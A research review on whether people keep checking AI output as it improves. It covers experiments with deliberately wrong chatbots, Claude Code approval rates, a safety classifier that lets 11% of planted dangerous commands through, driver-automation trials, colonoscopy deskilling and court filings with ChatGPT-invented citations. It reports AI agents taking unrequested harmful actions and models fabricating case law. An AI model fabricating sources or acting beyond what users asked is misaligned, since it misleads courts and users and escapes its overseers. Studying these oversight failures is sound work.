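A second experiment varied accuracy over a wider range, and the more accurate AI clearly helped. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation were true. Each person read ten accounts, half of them lies, alongside verdicts they believed came from a lie-detection algorithm. The verdicts were right 54% of the time for some people and 89% of the time for others.

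Loconte and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that someone rates a randomly chosen true account as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. People with the better model scored 0.76 and people with the worse one 0.57. The models alone scored 0.90 and 0.54. The difference between the two groups of people was 0.19, about half the 0.36 difference between the models. People with the worse model scored slightly higher than the model alone, but the difference was not significant.

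This is good evidence against the idea that a more accurate AI generally leaves people with worse results. It is weaker evidence about vigilance, because people are very bad at detecting lies and the participants had no way to look anything up. Even a careful participant could catch few of the model's errors, so becoming careless would have made little difference to her results.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, studied what people learn from an AI's errors. They showed 577 people an AI attempting to draw ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid for the opportunity to use the AI on further diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. The auction's rules made it best for participants to bid what they thought that opportunity was worth.

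Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. A participant who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the demonstrated rate, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. That is a drop of 20 cents, while the actual bids fell by 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the AI, so they may reasonably have expected to do worse than the demonstration. Even so, their bids responded only weakly to accuracy, and they undervalued the best tool most. Trust seems to have grown more slowly than accuracy here, so the experiment shows no sign of the growing over-trust that would make a better AI harmful.

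Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but the difference in bids was about a cent and could easily have been chance. If this holds elsewhere, people may not treat an error on an easy task as a warning that an AI's abilities are uneven. But bids measure willingness to use a tool, not to check it, and participants couldn't see the AI's diagrams until the study was over. They had also just seen a summary of how many errors the AI had made, which ordinary users rarely get.

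### Wrong answers that people accept

Experiments that hold the AI's accuracy fixed can show how often people accept its mistakes, but not whether people check less as it improves. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, who solved seven puzzles from a test of cognitive reflection. Each puzzle has an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents, but it costs five.

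Participants solving puzzles could ask a chatbot for help. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer on about half the puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer on the rest, always with a confident explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They were also about 12 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, than people working alone, and their confidence did not fall significantly when it gave wrong answers more often.

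Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They found that people adopted 73.2% of faulty answers. People rejected another 19.7% and solved the puzzle correctly, and rejected the remaining 7.1% but still got the puzzle wrong.

The figure covers only puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot, a little over half of them. In the first experiment, people consulted it and adopted its wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles where it was set to be wrong. Many would have made the same mistake alone, since the chatbot's wrong answer was the most tempting one and people without AI failed more than half the puzzles. The 14-point fall in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the damage. People were also counted as having surrendered based on their final answer, even if they had thought hard about the puzzle and were still fooled.

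Even this chatbot did not make people do worse on average. If it was right half the time, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone. Accepting its answers hurt them on the puzzles it got wrong but helped them a lot on the rest.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They still followed most of the faulty answers they received, but they rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% among participants who got neither pay nor feedback. Because participants got both or neither, the experiment can't separate the effects of pay and feedback. Feedback probably mattered a good deal, since it showed participants that the chatbot was often wrong.

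Puzzles with one tempting answer are rather unlike most work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to do six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and in the other two had a silent defect, which the tests did not catch. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

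Dissanayake and colleagues traced 71 silent defects and found that participants fixed 28 of them. When participants missed a defect, they usually believed the code was fine, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the misses.

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
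| Looked into a plausible problem that wasn't the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Only 6 of the 43 misses came from people who did nothing beyond the required tests. In most of the others, people ran further checks, but those checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the example in the instructions could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

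These results are a problem for anyone who measures vigilance by activity, because almost all of these people would be logged as having reviewed the code. Time was more informative. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of that gap must be time spent fixing the defect.

The experiment also suggests that caution may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the defects differed greatly in difficulty, so this result is only a lead for further research.

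### How a steady average can hide lost corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) shows that the accuracy of reviewers' final decisions, which an organisation would probably use to judge how well they are doing, can be badly misleading. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Three people answered each question without help, and three answered it with each of two kinds of AI assistance. Each group's verdict was the most common of its three answers.

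In one kind of assistance, Anthropic's model Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. People's overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on questions that Sonnet got right when it answered alone, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong. The table shows these results per 1,000 questions.

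| | Questions | People right without help | People right with Sonnet's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong alone | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet right alone | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

With help, people were right on 56 fewer of the questions that Sonnet had got wrong and on 48 more of those it had got right. The two changes nearly cancel out in the total, but the losses matter more for oversight. Sonnet would have supplied the extra 48 correct answers anyway, while the 56 lost were on questions where someone might have wanted a human.

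The problem was clearer with the second kind of assistance, in which Google's Gemini broke each question into parts and asked people to complete or review them. Judged by overall accuracy, which rose to 64.5%, the assistance was a success, but accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Write *a* for the AI's accuracy, *q*₁ for people's accuracy when it is right and *q*₀ for their accuracy when it is wrong. Then

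overall accuracy = *a* × *q*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *q*₀

As the AI improves, *q*₀, reviewers' accuracy when the AI is wrong, counts for less in their overall accuracy, which therefore becomes a poorer measure of whether they catch its mistakes. If the AI is right 99% of the time and reviewers' accuracy on the remaining 1% falls from 80% to 20%, their overall accuracy drops by only 0.6 points. A slight improvement on the other 99% would hide even that drop.

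Shi and colleagues describe these results as observational comparisons between conditions and do not claim that the assistance caused the changes. They sorted questions by whether the model was wrong when it answered alone, which is not always the same as whether it gave bad advice in the session. On two of the eight sets of questions, the models could search the web when tested alone but not when assisting people. On one of those sets, accuracy was 26 points lower with Sonnet's help, so worse advice, rather than worse checking, may explain some of the lost corrections.

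Deference to the AI seems to explain only some of people's errors. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. Choosing at random would have been right at least twice as often. These people did not know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they could not simply defer to it. Apparently, they also found the wrong answer more convincing. If so, telling reviewers to trust the AI less would not have helped them much, because they needed a reason to prefer the right answer.

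### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct advice, and in some of these experiments this caused more errors than the AI's mistakes did. The recruiters whose AI was always right had read that it was correct more than 99% of the time, but they still overrode about 15% of its recommendations and were wrong each time. Recruiters who described themselves as highly experienced gained less from this AI than others. The calculation above implies that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI rejected correct advice in about 18 of every 100 decisions and followed wrong advice in about 7.

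Loconte and colleagues found that people were especially unwilling to accept an accusation. On a 100-point scale, people with the better model moved its verdicts of lying about 17 points towards truthfulness, but its verdicts of truthfulness only 3 points towards lying. They disagreed most with the model's most confident verdicts, partly because a verdict at the end of the scale leaves more room for disagreement in one direction. But disagreement rose with the model's confidence only for verdicts of lying, so the reluctance to accuse seems real. People also slightly overrated themselves. When asked whether they or the algorithm had done better, even those with the 89% model leaned slightly towards themselves on average.

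People can also miss out on correct advice because they don't ask for it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people failed 29% of the puzzles for which the chatbot was set to give the right answer. They rarely rejected that answer once they had seen it, so most of these failures came from people who never opened the chat. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar gap in a medical study. Members of the public using leading AI models identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary sources.

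This failure does more harm as AI improves, because more of the advice is good. If an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, a checker who catches all 10 but wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs leaves about 20 errors, twice as many as if she had not checked. The calculation applies where a decision is either right or wrong, as in these experiments. A programmer who wrongly suspects a correct line of code will usually test it and lose only time. Still, a campaign to make people more suspicious of a very accurate AI could easily lead them to catch more of its errors but leave more errors in total.

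### Frequent errors, small stakes and short sessions

The AI in most of these experiments was much less accurate than AI people would choose to rely on. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the coding agent initially produced faulty code in four of six tasks. Shi and colleagues chose questions on which a model scored below 70%, because people could not have added much on questions it answered more accurately. In the most extreme case, researchers deliberately chose a problem the AI would get wrong and gave it to management consultants. According to Mollick, 84% of consultants working without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those using AI.

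Researchers use high error rates for a practical reason. At an error rate of 1%, someone judging ten items would usually see no errors, and measuring a catch rate would take thousands of participants. But the high error rates make the results hard to apply to a good AI. Because of the prevalence effect, catch rates at a 1% error rate may well be lower than these experiments suggest, though people would miss far fewer errors in total. When people consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot, they failed to correct about 80% of its wrong answers. About half its answers were wrong, so roughly 40 of every 100 led to a wrong result, compared with at most 5 for an AI with a 5% error rate.

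Planted errors may also be harder or easier to catch than natural ones. For its planted errors, Shaw and Nave's chatbot always gave the most tempting wrong answer available, which an ordinary chatbot might not. In the programming experiment, the fix rate for individual silent defects ranged from 8% to 75%, so a different selection of defects could have produced almost any average in that range.

Participants had little to lose from a mistake. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more. Others said much the same in interviews about their everyday use of AI. Moray's objection also applies here: if a mistake has no consequences for participants, those who accept a plausible answer may be making the right amount of effort. Professionals have more reason to check but often have less time. In Shaw and Nave's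 second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut regular chatbot users' accuracy from 20% to 12% on puzzles where the chatbot gave a faulty answer.

The sessions were also too short for people to learn much about the AI they were using. Participants arrived with opinions formed from other, mostly better, AI systems, and usually got no feedback to correct those opinions. Those who did get feedback seem to have adjusted. The programmers fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round. They then saw how their first three solutions had done, and fixed 51% in the second round, although practice may explain part of the rise. They checked about as often as before, but chose better tests and read the results more accurately. Shaw and Nave ask whether trust would grow or shrink as people gained experience with such a chatbot, but seven puzzles are too few to show which.

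## How checking changes over months of use

Usage records can show how someone's behavior changes over half a year of daily work with the same AI, which an hour-long experiment can't. In several of these records, people delegate more to the AI or check its work less as time goes on. But the records don't show how many errors people had the chance to catch, so the change could reflect either complacency or good sense.

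### Approving each step or stepping in

The largest records come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they concern its own product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. By default, the agent at the time asked for the user's approval before each action, but users could switch to full auto-approval, which let it act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions.

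Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Users with around ten sessions stopped it in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic interprets these figures together as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. A less flattering interpretation is that experienced users no longer look at most of what the agent does and interrupt only when a problem is obvious.

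The rise in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users still monitor the agent, but it doesn't show how many of its errors they catch. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% the user supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped the agent because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

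Suppose the agent makes errors in 10% of a new user's turns and she stops it in half of those, so she interrupts in 5% of turns. An experienced user interrupts in 9% of turns. If the agent also makes errors in 10% of her turns, she catches 90% of them. If she gives it harder work and it makes errors in 30% of her turns, she catches only 30% of them, although she interrupts nearly twice as often as the new user. Calling the shift harmful would require knowing how often the agent made errors for each group and how much harm the uncaught errors caused.

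Anthropic's figures for its own staff also don't show whether people caught a smaller share of the agent's mistakes over time. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3. If each intervention corrected one mistake, staff caught a smaller share only if mistakes per session fell by less than 39%.

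### Who stays, which model and which tasks

People who reach 750 sessions are unusual. Anthropic's figures by experience cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. They may have trusted the agent from the start. For example, 20 of 100 new users might always auto-approve while the other 80 always approve by hand. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the 80 do, the share who auto-approve doubles to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. Tracking only the people who eventually reach 750 sessions, starting from their first, would remove the effect of other users leaving.

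Anthropic points out that everyone began with manual approval, so part of the rise may also come from people finding the setting they would have preferred all along.

The models also improved during the study. A user's 750th session usually ran on a later model than her tenth, and a calibrated checker would check a better model less. But better models may not fully explain the change in checking. In Anthropic's data, turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It grew smoothly, but if only the model's ability mattered, one would expect it to jump at each new release. Users may therefore hand over more as they get used to an agent, even while the model stays the same. However, the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so this evidence covers only a tiny minority of turns.

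People also changed what they asked for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. More ambitious work needs more human input, which would raise the interruption rate even if users were no more watchful. It may also get less supervision per step. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

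### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

We can't judge from the approval rate whether people are complacent, because the rate will be high whenever most requests are safe. If 1% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect checker approves 99%. Someone who approves 97% refuses three times as many requests as she should and may still let every dangerous one through. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, catching all the dangerous ones rather than none lowers the approval rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

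Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, so they evidently don't approve everything. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found an error.

Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment in which it knew how many requests were dangerous. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

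The catch rate did fall, but over a single session rather than months. The testers also had no project of their own to lose. And Anthropic doesn't say whether testers were randomly assigned to see the command early or late, so those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with.

The company responded by making "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers had refused 6 of the 116 commands it let through, about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, and adding the testers' refusals would have raised the catch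 rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still get through.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. These figures come closer to measuring harm than approval rates do, but they exclude unflagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing different work.

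These findings come from a company reporting on its own product, using logs that outsiders can't examine. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer prompts, and it reports that auto mode users in organisations submit about 25% more code changes. In February it interpreted the move away from step-by-step approval as experienced users finding a better way to supervise, and in August it interpreted near-universal approval as a sign that step-by-step approval doesn't work. The two interpretations are compatible, and both favour a product with fewer prompts. The new default also makes the February measure unreliable for later studies, because users who let actions through without approving them may never have changed the settings.

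Users may check AI output less when it looks polished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, 12% of which produced an artifact such as a document, an app or a piece of code. In those conversations, users gave more detailed instructions, but they were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the AI's reasoning. If polish discourages checking, better models could reduce the share of errors users catch simply by producing more polished work. But users may have tested the code or shown the document to a colleague, which the conversation would not record. Judging whether the difference is harmful would require knowing how many errors the artifacts contained and how many remained when somebody used them. Data from a single week also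 can't show whether people question polished work less as they gain experience.

### Drivers over four weeks

Researchers can film drivers to see where their attention goes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people cars with partial automation for a month at a time. These cars steer and keep their distance by themselves, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

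IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes the first trial. Ten volunteers drove a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control, which handles only speed and distance, and ten drove a Volvo that also had Pilot Assist, which adds steering. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) found in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* that the Volvo drivers became more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone the longer they used Pilot Assist. With cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually.

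In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues extended the Volvo trial to 29 drivers in three groups. The table gives the share of motorway driving time each group spent on distractions such as phones, food and grooming.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist in weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
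| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. In the next two weeks, their distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. The increase looks like growing trust, but the last column is a reason for caution. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes in that second period, so 24.7% amounts to roughly nine minutes of distraction, and one driver could account for much of it.

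Group C used Pilot Assist far more and was distracted about a third of the time from the start. These drivers had the most refined version, in which Volvo had made the automatic steering more continuous and the warnings more insistent. Better automation went with less attention, as the claim about vigilance predicts. However, the researchers had also changed how they recruited drivers and had begun to stress the system's benefits in training, and Reagan and colleagues can't separate the effects of these changes.

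A second trial shows that escalated warnings can be a misleading measure of attention, because they can fall while attention gets worse. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people who had never used partial automation and drove a Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles on its Autopilot system. When the car did not detect the driver's hands on the wheel, it showed a reminder, and if the driver did not respond, the warnings escalated. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, but escalations fell by 64% because drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time. They also spent more of the seconds around each reminder looking away from the road or doing something else.

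It is unknown whether any of this made driving more dangerous. Reagan and colleagues say it is unclear whether people are safer with partial automation than without it, since a distracted driver may be safer in a car that keeps its lane than in one that does not. Settling the question would require comparing crashes or missed hazards per mile, with and without the system, on the same kinds of road.

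### Colonoscopy without the AI

People who rely on an AI for months may also become worse at the task itself. In colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies done *without* AI after four Polish centres had introduced it.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

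The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Zhou notes that it is unclear how patients came to be in the group examined without AI, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation. The later group contained more men, who have more adenomas, so the mix of men and women does not explain the fall. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. The detection rate also does not measure the share of adenomas that doctors found, since nobody knows how many the patients had.

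In Poland the doctors were still using AI for other patients, so they may have been less attentive without losing any skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) instead covers 5,013 examinations by 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

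Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. That would be reassuring about skill, but less so for a clinic that uses AI only on some days. Their own result also has a weakness, because AI had not improved the experienced doctors' detection, so those doctors may never have relied on it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes a three-year study at a single centre that also found no decline in unaided detection, though the research team included people who had developed the AI.

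Even if the Polish decline is real, patients may still have gained overall. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by a factor of 1.21. If AI raises the Polish doctors' original 28.4% by that factor, they find adenomas in 34.4% of examinations with AI. This 6-point gain equals the 6-point loss in examinations without AI, so patients as a whole benefit if doctors use AI in more than half of examinations.

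Budzyń and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that using AI had already weakened the unaided doctors in some of those trials. In that case, the factor of 1.21 should apply to 22.4%, giving 27.1%, slightly below the rate before the AI arrived. Choosing between these calculations would require the detection rate with AI at the same Polish centres.

### How much skill to keep in reserve

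An organisation whose automated checker sometimes breaks down has to fall back on its people. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model how good those people will be when it happens. They use the sensitivity *d′* from signal detection theory and assume that independent sources of evidence add up:

*d′*² = baseline + human skill + automated checker

In the model, skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice or training. The better the checker, the fewer errors extra skill prevents while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice and training. This happens even though nobody is complacent or mistaken and the organisation bears the full cost of every error.

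| Automated checker | Skill kept | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These simulated figures show how a better checker can leave people far less able to cope without it, at least until they retrain. Total harm still falls. Averaged over periods when the checker works and periods when it is broken, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest.

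That average assumes that errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker is working. In the simulation, the checker is broken about a fifth of the time. If more than about 40% of all errors arrived during these breakdowns, the organisation with the best checker would miss more errors than the one with the weakest. Errors could cluster this way if, for example, one software update both disabled the checker and introduced bugs.

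Gan and Gan also calculate how much skill an organisation needs in hand if it must meet a fixed standard throughout a breakdown. Let *K* be the skill that the standard requires, *q* the share of skill that survives each period, and *L* the number of periods before new training takes effect. With no earlier training about to pay off, the organisation must start with

*K* / *q*^(*L* − 1)

If 90% of skill survives each period and training takes four periods, an organisation needs to hold *K*/0.9³, or 1.372 times the required skill level *K*, to meet its standard until retraining finishes. If it holds exactly *K* and promises to retrain people when the checker fails, it will fall below its standard in the next period.

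### The missing measurement

None of these records tracks, over months, the share of errors people catch out of a known number. Anthropic's experiment used a known number of planted commands, but each tester encountered only one. In ordinary use, people who have stopped checking leave no record of the errors they missed, which is also why misplaced trust can last.

Gan and Gan propose a study that would fill the gap. Researchers would plant known errors in work they had otherwise verified, and introduce the automated checker to teams in random order. They would test each team repeatedly, sometimes with the checker switched off. Comparing teams on the same date, when some had used the checker longer than others, would separate the effect of experience from the effects of changes in models and tasks.

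The study would have to be large. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases are enough to distinguish a team that catches 50% of errors from one that catches 90%, but not to detect the loss of skill over a single period. Reliably detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 40% would take roughly 390 planted errors at each date. A company with millions of sessions could supply that many, but a single user could not. The study would also have to measure the AI's own error rate at each date, because if that rate fell by more than a sixth, fewer errors would escape even though the catch rate had dropped from 50% to 40%.

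## Accidents and failures in which an unchecked error got through

Accident investigators start with an error that did harm and work back to the people who could have stopped it. Their findings, and those of courts, show in detail how particular errors got through and give some idea of whether an error does more harm when people have stopped expecting one.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental system that did all the driving on a mapped route. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

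| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency but suppresses braking for a second | Looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
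| 0.02 | | Starts to steer left |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it failed to predict where she was going. Uber had added the one-second delay in braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake hard unnecessarily. During that second the system gave no warning, and Uber relied on the operator to see the danger.

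Her phone streamed a television programme for the entire trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On the previous lap, she had looked there for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and prevent the crash.

The board called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It wrote that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so a better system is more likely to make its operator complacent. That generalisation comes from earlier research, and the crash adds little evidence for it, because nobody knows how closely the operator would have watched a worse car. This car was also not especially good, since it could not anticipate people crossing away from crosswalks, and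 operators told investigators that they routinely met such people. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Even if she had never needed to intervene, those runs would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that emergencies occur on no more than about 4% of runs.

Earlier in the same trip, the system had sounded an alert before disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to a warning. But an operator who gets warnings may come to wait for them, and in the emergency the system gave its only warning a fifth of a second before impact.

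Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it still identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, so the operator in the crash was probably not unusual. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

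Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to that ranking. He argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine runs, and that the word "complacency" places the fault in the operator's mind. His argument is close to Moray's objection. It is persuasive when attention wanders, but less so when someone starts a television programme before driving off, although a company with 18 known offenders should have expected that too.

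### Court filings with invented citations

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, lawyers in New York opposed a motion by citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

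Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly counts court decisions from around the world that found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented, so it leaves out mere accusations and anything no court noticed. It held 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and Charlotin told NPR at the time that there had been very few before April. By 17 May 2026 it held 1,455. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) gives a later figure of more than 2,293.

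The 2025 figures imply about two new cases a day in the spring and early summer of that year. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), published in October, cites a public tracker with 2,203 cases. Of these, 1,264 are from 2026, which is more than four a day. The pace has roughly doubled, or risen somewhat less if the database was missing more cases when it was new.

Most penalties are small. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* puts US sanctions in the first quarter of 2026 at about $145,000, nearly all of it from two cases, one in Oregon ($109,700) and one in a federal appeals court ($30,000). According to ABA Journal, the Oregon judge called that case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume". A federal judge in New York ended a case over fake citations and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, as Law360's *Atty With False AI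 Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports.

The count could be rising even if people check as carefully as before, because it also depends on how many documents people draft with AI, what share of them contain an invented citation, and how often a court notices one that the filer missed. Suppose people file 10,000 such documents, 5% contain an invented citation, and filers miss half of those. Then 250 documents with invented citations reach the courts. That number doubles to 500 if people file twice as many documents or if they stop checking altogether.

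Use has grown. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which text flagged as AI-generated rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Williams also cites surveys in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in one year. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) finds that people without a lawyer brought 11.33% of federal civil cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% afterwards. These people often can't afford the legal databases they would need to check a citation. Growth on this scale could explain a doubling of cases even if nobody had become less careful.

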